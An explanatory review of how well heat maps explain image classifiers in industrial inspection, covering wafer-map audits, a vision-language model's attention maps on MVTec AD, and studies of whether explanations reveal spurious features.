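ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, and a weak model might be easier to explain because it relies on fewer pixels. The researchers checked this on 140 wafers that all four models classified correctly. ViT-Tiny scored 0.216 on these wafers and the others scored between 0.452 and 0.554, so differences in accuracy don't seem to explain the gap.

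Rollout had the best deletion score in eight of the nine classes. The exception was near-full, where almost every die has failed and the order of deletion matters little. Rollout's worst score, 0.593, was for "none". This makes sense because the evidence for "none" is the absence of a pattern, and deleting dies doesn't necessarily create one.

### Why the correlations don't measure faithfulness

The rank correlation in the table compares the order of the map's pixels with the positions of the failed dies. It is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, it measures plausibility (whether the map matches the failed dies), not faithfulness (whether the map reflects what the classifier used). Rollout's correlation of 0.318 is far above the Grad-CAM values of 0.015 to 0.042, but this does not confirm the deletion scores.

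A classifier could do fairly well on this dataset while ignoring the failed dies. Tolani turned every failed die into a working one, leaving only the wafer's layout (the arrangement of its dies), and trained a network to identify the original defect pattern from the layout alone, excluding the "none" class. The network reached a macro-F1 of 0.383, compared with 0.856 for the same kind of network trained on the full maps and about 0.125 for guessing. The F1 from layout alone was 0.90 for edge rings and 0.21 for scratches. Tolani suggests that certain layouts may be prone to certain defects during manufacturing.

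If a classifier recognised an edge ring from the layout, a heat map that highlighted the ring would correlate strongly with the failed dies but misrepresent what the classifier used. A faithful map would highlight the layout features, so it would correlate only weakly with the failed dies.

Tolani's experiment shows that this spurious feature is available, but not that a network uses it when its input also includes the failed dies. The audit's networks had less layout information, because resizing every map to 64 by 64 pixels hides how many dies fit across the wafer. Still, ViT-Tiny's rollout maps had recurring bright spots near the wafer's rim in most classes. Jia and colleagues think these likely reflect the transition between wafer and background, which is part of the layout. Nobody has tested whether ViT-Tiny's predictions depend on this transition.

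### Does a map work better when it uses the model's own operations?

To explain their results, Jia and colleagues hypothesise that a map's faithfulness under a given test is limited by how far its calculation is from the operations the model uses to reach its decision. They call this the native-readout hypothesis. Rollout uses the attention matrices that carry information to the summary token, whereas Grad-CAM estimates importance indirectly from gradients.

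Two further experiments on ViT-Tiny seem to support this. Attention from the last layer alone, which is native but ignores the earlier layers, had a deletion score of 0.367, between full rollout and chance. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as random order. Since ViT-Tiny's patches are small, the researchers conclude that Grad-CAM's problem isn't just that its cells are coarse.

The Grad-CAM experiment is weaker than it looks, though. In their example, Grad-CAM's map of ViT-Tiny is blank, so the order in which pixels are removed is arbitrary. The map is probably blank because they took gradients at the last layer. Only the summary token affects the decision after that point, so the gradients for the patches would be zero. That would be a fault in how they applied Grad-CAM to this transformer, and we could conclude little from it about gradients in general.

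Grad-CAM can work well on a vision transformer. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven map methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.336 (lower is better), compared with 0.413 for rollout and 0.512 for random order. The hypothesis predicts the opposite ranking of Grad-CAM and rollout. Grad-CAM did better partly because it explains one particular class, which rollout doesn't. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475, worse than rollout's. Their classifier was only 57% accurate, but they argue that a map should reflect a model's decisions however good the model is.

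RISE is a further problem for the hypothesis. It uses only the model's outputs for thousands of randomly masked images and none of its internal operations, so by the hypothesis it should be at a disadvantage. The table compares RISE with the other maps for one trained model of each type. The last column shows the results of the deletion test with blurring instead of zeros.

| Classifier and its usual map | Random order | Usual map | RISE | Usual map, pixels blurred |
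|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.475 | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

RISE beat every native map by a wide margin. Jia and colleagues respond that the hypothesis predicts which classifier and map suit each other, not which map is best overall. They add that the four classifiers score almost alike with RISE, so the large differences in the "usual map" column come from the maps rather than the classifiers. That inference seems sound, but the hypothesis is of limited use to an engineer who wants the most faithful map, because it allows the most distant method to score highest.

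### The score depends on how pixels disappear

RISE had an advantage in this test because it finds important pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, and the deletion test checks them the same way. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, RISE and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when removed pixels are set to zero. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, plain gradients are optimal.

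For example, suppose pixel A has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3. Setting A to zero changes the output by 0.9 and setting B to zero changes it by 0.6, so A is more important by this test. Adding 0.5 to A changes the output by 0.5 and adding 0.5 to B changes it by 1.5, so B is more important by this test. Both rankings are correct because removing a pixel's value and increasing it by a fixed amount test different properties of the model.

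The same dependence appears in deep networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on a network trained on ImageNet and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably depending on what replaced the removed pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike normal ones. In the breast MRI study, replacing patches with an extreme dark value gave every method a score between 0.346 and 0.358, while a random order scored 0.355, so the test could hardly distinguish a good map from a useless one.

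On the wafers, blurring reversed much of the ranking. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM became the best pair, and ViT-Tiny with rollout fell to third, almost level with Swin-Tiny. Jia and colleagues argue that blurring is the less suitable test here, because a blurred cluster of failed dies may still be recognisable as a cluster. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blurring in their original deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

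This is a reasonable defence, but replacing pixels with zeros leaves holes in the wafer. The blurred scores are also hard to interpret, because the audit reports random-order scores only for zeros. For ResNet18, a score of 0.559 could be well below chance or no better than chance, depending on how much blurring affects that network.

Wafer maps allow a more natural edit than either of these. An engineer can mark a failed die as working, which removes the evidence of failure and leaves an ordinary-looking wafer. The equivalent edit in a photograph would be to replace a damaged block with the same block from a sound product.

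### The same audit on MVTec AD

Jia and colleagues repeated an exploratory version of the audit on MVTec AD. They pooled all 15 product categories, trained the same four types of network to tell defective products from defect-free ones, and tested the maps on 200 images of defective products. This time the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and they trained each one only once. IoU measures how much a map overlaps the defect mask.

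| Classifier | Deletion, usual map | Deletion, RISE | IoU, usual map | IoU, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

The results are almost the reverse of those on wafers. Rollout had the worst deletion score of the usual maps, and RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used it. The researchers suggest that ImageNet training gave the networks very different internal features, and that ViT-Tiny's attention no longer matched the evidence for its decisions. Finer masks for RISE didn't help consistently.

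RISE's scores suggest another explanation. An area of 0.938 means that DenseNet121's confidence in a defect averaged about 94% as more of the image was zeroed. The zeroed areas may have looked like damage, as the blanked-out connectors on the circuit boards may have. If nearly every masked image scores as defective, the scores vary too little to show which regions matter, and RISE's map will be mostly noise.

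ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped the defects most but had a poor deletion score, so an engineer who chose a map by its IoU would have picked the least faithful of the usual maps. The overlap figures are also doubtful. The audit gives the median as the cut-off, so each map should highlight half of the image. Defects cover roughly 4% of a defective MVTec AD image on average, which would limit the average IoU to about 0.08. The actual cut-off was therefore probably stricter.

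### When the map misses the defect

Jia and colleagues propose a procedure based on their experience. Engineers first decide what the map is for, such as checking the model or guiding a human reviewer, and measure how well the model classifies. They then choose a map that fits the model's structure: Grad-CAM for models that end in a spatial grid, or rollout for transformers with a summary token. Next, they run the deletion and insertion tests and compare the results with those from a random order, RISE and a second way of removing pixels. If the map does poorly, they look for the cause before anyone relies on the map. RISE took 4,000 model runs per image in the audit, so the researchers recommend it for offline checks rather than live display.

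Suppose a classifier labels a wafer "edge ring" but its heat map highlights the centre. If Grad-CAM produced the map from the audit's ResNet18 or DenseNet121, the inspector can conclude almost nothing about the classifier, because such maps predicted its behaviour no better than chance. If the map comes from a method that clearly beat random order on similar wafers, the mismatch is a reason to suspect a spurious feature. It isn't proof, because a method with a good average score can still produce misleading maps. Rollout's deletion scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.233, larger than their mean.

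The inspector can test this by editing the wafer map. Changing the failed dies in the ring to working ones, while leaving any scattered failures elsewhere, produces a map close to that of an ordinary "none" wafer. If the classifier then predicts "none", it was using the ring and the heat map was wrong. If it still predicts "edge ring", it is relying on something else. Adding the same ring to "none" wafers with other layouts would help show whether it is relying on the layout.

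## A vision-language model that finds defects without pointing to them

The wafer classifiers in Jia and colleagues' audit learned their nine classes from labelled examples. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so an engineer can describe the inspection task in words instead of training the model on such examples. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) studied whether one such model, Clef-flash, also shows where the defects it detects are. The most obvious heat map scored the defect lower than the rest of the picture, even though the model's verdicts depended on the defect.

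The study is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Lee preregistered the experiments, writing down the hypotheses and decision rules before running them. Two follow-ups are a partial exception, because Lee designed them after a review of the first results.

### A probability for each answer

Clef-flash is a decision model. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines this as a model that reads a state $s$, a question $q$ and a set of allowed answers $\mathcal{O}$, and returns a probability distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,q,\mathcal{O})$ over those answers in a single pass, without generating text. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released Clef-flash and a larger version, Clef, in October 2026. The company's *Introducing Clef* (2026) describes them as open-source models for high-speed classification. In the experiments, Lee asked Clef-flash whether the product had a visible defect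 or other anomaly, with "true" and "false" as the allowed answers. Each request also named the product and stated that the task was industrial inspection.

The model has two parts. The large part, called the backbone, is a version of the multimodal network Qwen3.5-9B that Cloudflare trained further. It turns the photograph into a 16 by 16 grid of image tokens, each a list of numbers describing one area, and the text into more tokens. As the tokens pass through the layers, each one collects information from the tokens before it. The image comes first, so the question's tokens can collect information from it.

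The small part, called the head, turns the backbone's results into a score for each answer. It works mainly from a few summary vectors for the question, the answers and the last token. Its own attention layers can also draw on every token, including the image tokens, but a learned gate scales down what they contribute.

The score for "true" minus the score for "false" is the decision margin $m$, and the probability of a defect is

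$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

By default, the model reports a defect when the margin is above zero, or equivalently when the probability is above one half.

### Uneven detection

Clef-flash had an average image AUROC of 0.924 on MVTec AD without being adapted to the products. On the newer MVTec AD 2, it reached only 0.668, and for five of the eight products, Lee could not show that it beat chance. Results also varied within MVTec AD, where the AUROC for pills was 0.517.

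Cloudflare hasn't published Clef-flash's training data, which may include MVTec AD. Lee checked for signs of this by comparing Clef-flash with WinCLIP, an older detector that matches image patches against text descriptions of undamaged and damaged products. If Clef-flash had an advantage only on familiar images, its lead over WinCLIP should have shrunk on the newer MVTec AD 2, but it grew by 0.099. Lee calls the test weak because WinCLIP scored 0.548 on that dataset, which is close to chance.

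The model misses many defects at the default threshold because the probabilities it gives defective products are too low. At that threshold, it detected 43.6% of the defects in the 70% of MVTec AD's test images that Lee reserved for final measurements. Setting the threshold using thirty images of defect-free products raised this to 71.2%, with false alarms on 3.6% of defect-free products.

### Why the head's map needs controls

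The head produces the verdict, so its attention weights seem a natural source for a heat map. Clef-flash doesn't return these weights, so Lee recomputed them. For the answer "true", Lee averaged the weights on each image token over the head's two routing layers to get a 16 by 16 map, then enlarged and smoothed it.

Lee calculated pixel AUROC separately within each image and averaged the results, so images with large defects counted no more than those with small ones. Across the 1,258 defective images in MVTec AD, the head's map averaged 0.391. A defective pixel therefore ranked below a normal pixel from the same image about 61% of the time.

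| Map | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Head's attention | 0.391 | 0.443 |
| Head's attention for another image of the same product | 0.561 | 0.529 |
| Fixed centre map | 0.760 | 0.824 |

VisA is another public inspection dataset. The fixed centre map is a round blob, brightest in the middle, that is the same for every image. It scores well because products, and hence defects, tend to be near the middle of the image. Without this control, a map that scored 0.70 would look like a reasonable guide to the defect, though it would score lower than a blob that doesn't depend on the image.

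The second control replaces each map with one from another picture of the same product. Suppose a model always highlights the bristles of a toothbrush, and most toothbrush defects are in the bristles. Its maps would score well and might even beat the centre map, but exchanging them between toothbrushes would not change their scores. A map has to score higher than the one that replaces it to show that it responds to the individual image. Deng's comparison with masks from other images corrects overlap scores for the same reason.

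Here the correct map scored 0.170 lower than the exchanged one. A general tendency to highlight certain parts of a product can't explain this, because the exchanged map shows the same tendency. Attention was stronger on the object than on the background, but within the object the map's score fell further, to 0.289.

A score below 0.5 is still informative, since swapping bright and dark would turn 0.391 into 0.609. But the reversed map would also be a poor guide, because 0.609 is well below the centre map's 0.760. Lee declined to propose it as a way of finding defects because the decision to reverse it would come after seeing the result. The pattern also doesn't hold for the larger Clef, whose map scored 0.549 on MVTec AD, no better than the map from another image.

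### Hiding the image from the head

Lee then blocked all of the head's attention layers from reading the 256 image tokens. The image AUROC did not change measurably, and no image's verdict changed at the default threshold.

This is possible because the backbone transfers the relevant image information into the summary vectors before the head runs. The backbone can also answer the question without the head, and its answers ranked the images about as well as the head's on both MVTec AD and VisA. The verdict hardly depends on the head's attention to the image.

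The attention map does describe that side path correctly. Replacing the 32 positions with the most attention changed the margin more than replacing 32 random positions, but only by 0.005. At a probability of 0.5, that is about a tenth of a percentage point.

The head's attention looks like the kind of native operation that Jia and colleagues favour in their hypothesis, but even a native operation can contribute almost nothing to a model's output. Hiding the tokens is an easy way to check this before spending time interpreting the map.

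### The backbone's attention changes with the question

The backbone also has attention weights, which gave a very different map. Lee averaged the attention from the question's tokens to the image tokens over eight layers. The resulting map scored 0.863 on MVTec AD, above every control.

In a follow-up, Lee used the same images but removed the inspection context (the task, the product's name and the note about a production line) from some of the requests. The scores below are for the final test images.

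| Question about the image | Inspection context | Pixel AUROC of backbone's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product have a defect? | Kept | 0.862 |
| Does it show the product? | Kept | 0.708 |
| Is it in colour? | Kept | 0.613 |
| Does it show the product? | Dropped | 0.271 |
| Is it in colour? | Dropped | 0.314 |
| Is the background uniform? | Dropped | 0.389 |

Only the map for the inspection question beat the fixed centre map, which scored about 0.76. Without the context, the maps scored below chance, partly because attention moved off the object.

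It is reasonable for attention to move when the question is no longer about defects. But using the map carelessly is risky, because an inspection tool that sent a generic request, such as one for a description of the picture, could produce a map that avoids the defect, even with the same weights and photograph. The requests without context differ from the original in several ways, so the experiment can't identify which words matter.

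The image tokens don't change with the question, because they come before it and collect information only from earlier tokens. Lee confirmed this on 20 images of one product. The question instead affects where its own tokens collect information. The head's map hardly changed, with scores between 0.383 and 0.391 for every request.

### Probing for the location

A probe is a separate calculation that tests whether a network's internal states contain a certain piece of information. Lee's probe measures the distance from the state at each image position to the nearest state from sixty images of defect-free examples of the same product. Positions far from all of these states get a high score. The method is similar to PatchCore's, but uses Clef-flash's states in place of patch features.

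The probe's map scored 0.897 on MVTec AD, 0.137 more than the centre map, so the backbone's states contain the defect's location. On VisA, the evidence was marginal across the whole image but clearer within the object.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so Lee treats the probe as a test of what information is present, not as an explanation of the verdict. Tolani's experiment with wafer layouts had the same limitation.

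### Replacing the defect with sound material

To test what the model's verdict depends on, Lee divided each image into 8 by 8 blocks and replaced some of them with the matching blocks from the most similar defect-free training image. These blocks are more likely to look normal than the zeros or blur used in a deletion test.

When Lee replaced all the blocks that contained part of the defect, the verdict changed to "sound" in 76.2% of the defective images that the model had detected. Replacing the same number of random blocks away from the defect changed it in only 3.4%. The model missed more than half of the defects at its default threshold, and both percentages exclude these.

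Replacing a block can leave a visible seam, and the position of a block might matter regardless of what it contains. Lee therefore ran further comparisons on the margin:

| Comparison | Difference in margin |
|---|---|
| Removing all defect blocks, compared with an equal region elsewhere on the object with similar seams | Falls by 1.31 more |
| Pasting defect blocks into a sound image, compared with pasting sound blocks from another image (objects) | Rises by 1.36 more |
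| The same pasting test on textures | Rises by 3.44 more |

A fall of 1.31 would lower a defect probability of 0.70 to about 0.39, enough to reverse the verdict. The pasting test is particularly useful because it works in the opposite direction. If the seams had caused the effect, sound blocks pasted in the same places should have raised the margin about as much.

The verdict usually depended on the defect, even though the head's map was off it. An engineer would normally take such a map as a sign of a spurious feature. Retraining the model to ignore what the map highlighted would have been a mistake, because blocking the head's attention to the whole image had no effect on detection.

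However, the test doesn't show that the model avoids spurious features. In 23.8% of the detected images, the verdict remained "defective" after Lee replaced every defect block. The replacement may have left seams that looked like damage, or the model may have been relying on something else in the picture. These images would be a good place to start looking for spurious features. Lee also points out that no control rules out the possibility that the model responds to foreign patterns that aren't defects, so a harmless sticker might raise the margin as a scratch does.

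### A plausible map with no sign of faithfulness

The backbone's attention agreed well with the defect masks. To check whether engineers should trust it, Lee replaced one block at a time and compared the fall in the margin with the attention on that block. The rank correlation was close to zero for both the backbone's attention (0.030) and the head's (−0.016).

This result counts more clearly against the head's map, which the token-hiding test had already ruled out. For the backbone, the check may be too noisy to show whether the map is faithful. If a scratch crosses four blocks, replacing one of them leaves three quarters of the scratch visible, and the margin may hardly change. A map made from the falls in the margin located the defect poorly, with a pixel AUROC of 0.630. On a smaller set of images, the AUROC was 0.632 when the replacement blocks came from sound images, 0.524 when they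 were blurred, and 0.514 when they were inpainted with generated content. The near-zero correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the backbone's map is unfaithful, though there is no good evidence that it is faithful.

Lee also intended to include a gradient map but couldn't run it on the available hardware. This gap is important because a gradient traces the score back through the summary vectors and the backbone to the image, which is the path that seems to produce the verdict. The study shows that the head's attention is a bad map for these models, but not whether a more conventional heat map would have found the defect.

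### Products that break the pattern

The averages hide large differences between the 15 MVTec AD categories. The head's map scored reliably below chance in eight categories and above chance in one, with no clear result in the other six. An engineer therefore can't assume that the map avoids the defect on a given product.

The dependence on the defect also varied between categories. In six categories, replacing a single defective block lowered the margin more than replacing a single sound one, and the effect was by far the largest in leather. In cable and grid, replacing the sound block lowered the margin more. With categories weighted equally, the average difference was 0.172 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.369), so the effect might not hold for products in general.

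Some of the weak cases have plausible explanations. For bottles and tiles, replacing one block had little effect but replacing the whole defect had a large one, perhaps because part of the defect is enough for the model to detect it. The effect on pills was small in both tests, but the model barely detects defective pills, so there are few successful detections to explain.

The evidence also comes from one family of models. Clef has a larger and newer backbone, Qwen3.8-27B, but uses the same kind of head. Lee did not run the token-hiding test or the block replacements on VisA. Lee calls the idea that other decision models behave like this "a hypothesis".

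### Three ways to recover a location

Lee tried three ways to get a usable location from Clef-flash and compared them with dedicated detectors on the same images.

Lee first tried asking the model where the defect was, by adding nine yes-or-no questions to the request, one for each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. The cell with the highest probability overlapped the defect in 78.4% of the images, compared with 60.3% for always choosing the central cell. This method needs no training or defect-free images, and it left detection unchanged. But the resulting map was no better than one that marks the whole object, and on VisA it was worse than the centre map.

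The second was to train the head to attend to defects. Lee did this by pasting artificial defects into normal VisA images, which provides masks without manual labelling. On MVTec AD, which wasn't used in this training, the map's score rose from 0.391 to 0.896. Detection got slightly worse, with image AUROC falling by 0.031 to 0.043 across three training runs. When Lee trained on MVTec AD and tested on VisA instead, the map didn't beat the centre map, and in two of the three runs the model also lost much of its ability to answer ordinary yes-or-no questions about text.

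The third was to read the backbone, using either its attention or the probe, at whichever layer worked best on a separate set of labelled images.

| Method | Sound images needed | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Head's attention, as released | 0 | 0.391 |
| Asking about nine regions | 0 | 0.816 |
| Backbone's attention, best layer | 0 | 0.888 |
| Head after teaching | 0 for the tested product | 0.896 |
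| Probe, best layer | 60 | 0.933 |
| WinCLIP | 0 | 0.877 |
| WinCLIP+ | 1 | 0.964 |
| PatchCore | 16 | 0.979 |

WinCLIP+, the version of WinCLIP that also uses defect-free images, scored higher with one such image than the probe did with sixty. A factory that wants to show operators where a defect is would therefore do better to run a dedicated detector alongside Clef-flash. The detector's map would show where the product looks abnormal, but it couldn't explain Clef-flash's decision because it would come from a different model.

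Training the head doesn't provide that explanation either. After training, the attention on each block still had a rank correlation of only 0.002 with the fall in the margin when Lee replaced that block. The training rewarded the head for attending to the artificial defects, which it could do without the verdict depending on that attention.

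## Spurious features that heat maps fail to reveal

Lee could check what Clef-flash's verdicts depended on because the defect masks showed which blocks to replace. An engineer looking for a spurious feature has no such mask, and may not suspect any feature in particular. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help in this situation. They planted spurious features, or cues, in the training images of several classifiers, so they knew what each classifier relied on and could test whether an explanation revealed it.

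### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified ten breeds of dog. The planted cues were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class. In the bone-age data, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays in the "pre-puberty" class.

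Training on marked images doesn't guarantee that a model uses the mark. Adebayo and colleagues therefore took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x\text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays makes the model label 90 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues classed a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They acknowledge that a model classed as normal could still rely on a spurious feature they had not planted.

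They tested four kinds of heat map: input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive signals back to the pixels). They compared the maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the four methods for bone age.

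| Comparison | A high value means | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the cue, against a mask of the cue | The map finds a known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | The map gives no warning of an unknown cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | False alarms are likely | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
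| Normal model's map of an image with the cue, against a mask of the cue | False alarms are likely | 0.46–0.61 | – |

When the tag was in the picture, the spurious models' maps matched it moderately to well. They hardly matched the blur. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison with blur, so the size of this gap is uncertain.)

However, the normal models' maps also highlighted the tag, even though these models did not use it. On dog breeds, the normal models' gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the spurious models' maps (0.76 versus 0.71). A bright tag on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Such maps may highlight any sharp, high-contrast shape.

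Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag when it was missing from the image. This is harder to accept, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on that comparison. Those scores indicate weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the spurious and normal models' maps did differ. To know whether the tag caused the difference, we would need to know how similar the maps of two normal models are.

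### Differences that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise these measures as extremely difficult to interpret. In a simple test, they applied the same procedure to perfect maps and maps of pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 for finding a known cue, but the noise maps scored 0.965.

They proposed a different measure. For each cue, they trained 100 networks on simple computer-generated shapes with the cue and 100 without it. They then trained a second classifier to predict from a single explanation whether the network that produced it had been trained with the cue. They tested this classifier on 60 networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

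With integrated gradients on three-dimensional shapes, the second classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class that never had it. On flat shapes, it was right for only 59% to 69% of such images. The cues included a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. Cardozo and colleagues point out that a person would see no obvious sign of the cue in many of these maps.

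So a heat map can contain evidence of a cue that the viewer doesn't notice. But the second classifier learned from 140 networks, each labelled by whether it had learned that particular cue. A factory with one trained model and no suspected cue can't build such a classifier.

### Asking people to judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that aren't heat maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected a prediction.

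TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the spurious and normal models looked alike. The user therefore has to think of testing for the tag. A related method finds concepts automatically by cutting the images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

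In the human study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
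|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who weren't warned, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with heat maps and 4 without them, so the maps had some effect. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only warned participants who used TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below 3. Influential training images didn't help participants distinguish the spurious model from the normal one at all. The medians are fairly crude evidence, since warned participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious model above the normal one.

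An earlier experiment suggests that people hesitate to reject a model even when its heat map is clearly off the object. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate at telling empty skies from empty forests, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the heat maps highlighted them. Most of the 54 participants noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected. Yet the median ratings for models that relied on spurious features were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of map, and some participants still recommended these models.

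### Wolves, huskies and snow

These results seem to conflict with a well-known demonstration in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals as wolves whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture.

The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mislabelled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with maps from LIME, which approximates the classifier around one image with a simpler model.

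| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped, but the task was easier than the one Adebayo and colleagues set. Nearly half the students had suspected the snow before they saw a map, probably because both errors pointed to it. The researchers also asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. An inspection model that has learned to rely on a fixture may make no such errors on the factory's test images. Since the students never judged a good classifier, we don't know how often they would have wrongly blamed the background.

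An engineer who knows the cue in advance looks at different maps and notices different things in them. Someone who suspects the hospital tag can choose an X-ray that has one, request the map for "pre-puberty", and check one small area. Adebayo and colleagues recommend these steps for confirming a suspicion. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look at X-rays without tags or at maps for another class. Even if a map highlights the tag, it may be one of several bright spots, and the engineer has no reason to single it out.

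Even an engineer who suspects that a model relies on a tag can get false alarms, because a normal model's heat map will often highlight the tag too. So the engineer still needs a perturbation test.

### Cues without a clear location

A heat map marks positions, so it works well for spurious features confined to one place, such as a tag or a clamp. The blur in the 2022 experiment covered the whole background, so even a map that correctly highlighted all of it would not show whether the model used the blur, the colour or the scenery. In the wolf pictures, the position was enough because the highlighted area contained something the students could name.

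Inspection images have many properties of this kind, such as focus, exposure, colour tint and the fine noise that affected Kauffmann and colleagues' detectors. A model that relies on one of them may not produce an evenly bright map, but *Leakage-Safe Machine Learning for Hydrogen Embrittlement Detection in 316L Stainless Steel* (2026) assumes that it would. The study's Grad-CAM maps of microscope images of steel had bright spots, often where the surface texture resembled known hydrogen damage. The study infers from these spots that the network responds to local features and not to overall brightness or contrast, which "would produce activation across the entire image".

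The blur experiment gives reason to doubt this. Those models demonstrably relied on a property of the whole background, but their maps didn't match the background. The maps came from gradient methods and not Grad-CAM, so the result doesn't refute the steel study. Changing the brightness and contrast of some of the steel images and rerunning the network would give better evidence than the shape of the map does.

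### A cue that is missing from the test image

A model can also make an error because a cue is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep training images but left the test images unmarked. The network had learned to rely on the square to identify sheep, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows.

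For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal. An engineer who saw that map might conclude that the network had based its prediction on the sheep itself and confused it with a cow.

Bacha and George instead traced the error back to regions of the training images. Their method starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ describes how the loss would react to small changes in those weights. If a training image $x_i$ and the test image $x$ have gradients in similar directions, a training step on $x_i$ should also reduce the error on $x$. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures this:

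$$S(x_i, x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\big)$$

Suppose a network has only two weights and the test image's gradient is (3, 4). A training image with gradient (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, and one with gradient (−4, 3) has a similarity of 0. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of $x_i$, which gives a heat map of the pixels that most affect the training image's influence on this test image.

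The most influential training images for the misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square. This ranking alone would not have revealed much, because the sheep training images had the square anyway. The heat map within the training image exposed the spurious feature by highlighting the square more than the animal.

Bacha and George checked separately that such maps find influential pixels. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the model for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead.

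The evidence on missing cues is weaker because it comes from one example image. A larger experiment varied the share of dog training images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%, and the maps increasingly highlighted the patch as the share rose. But the test images were ships with the patch added, so the cue was present. The sheep comparison also puts Grad-CAM at a slight disadvantage, because it might have revealed the square if Bacha and George had applied it to a training image.

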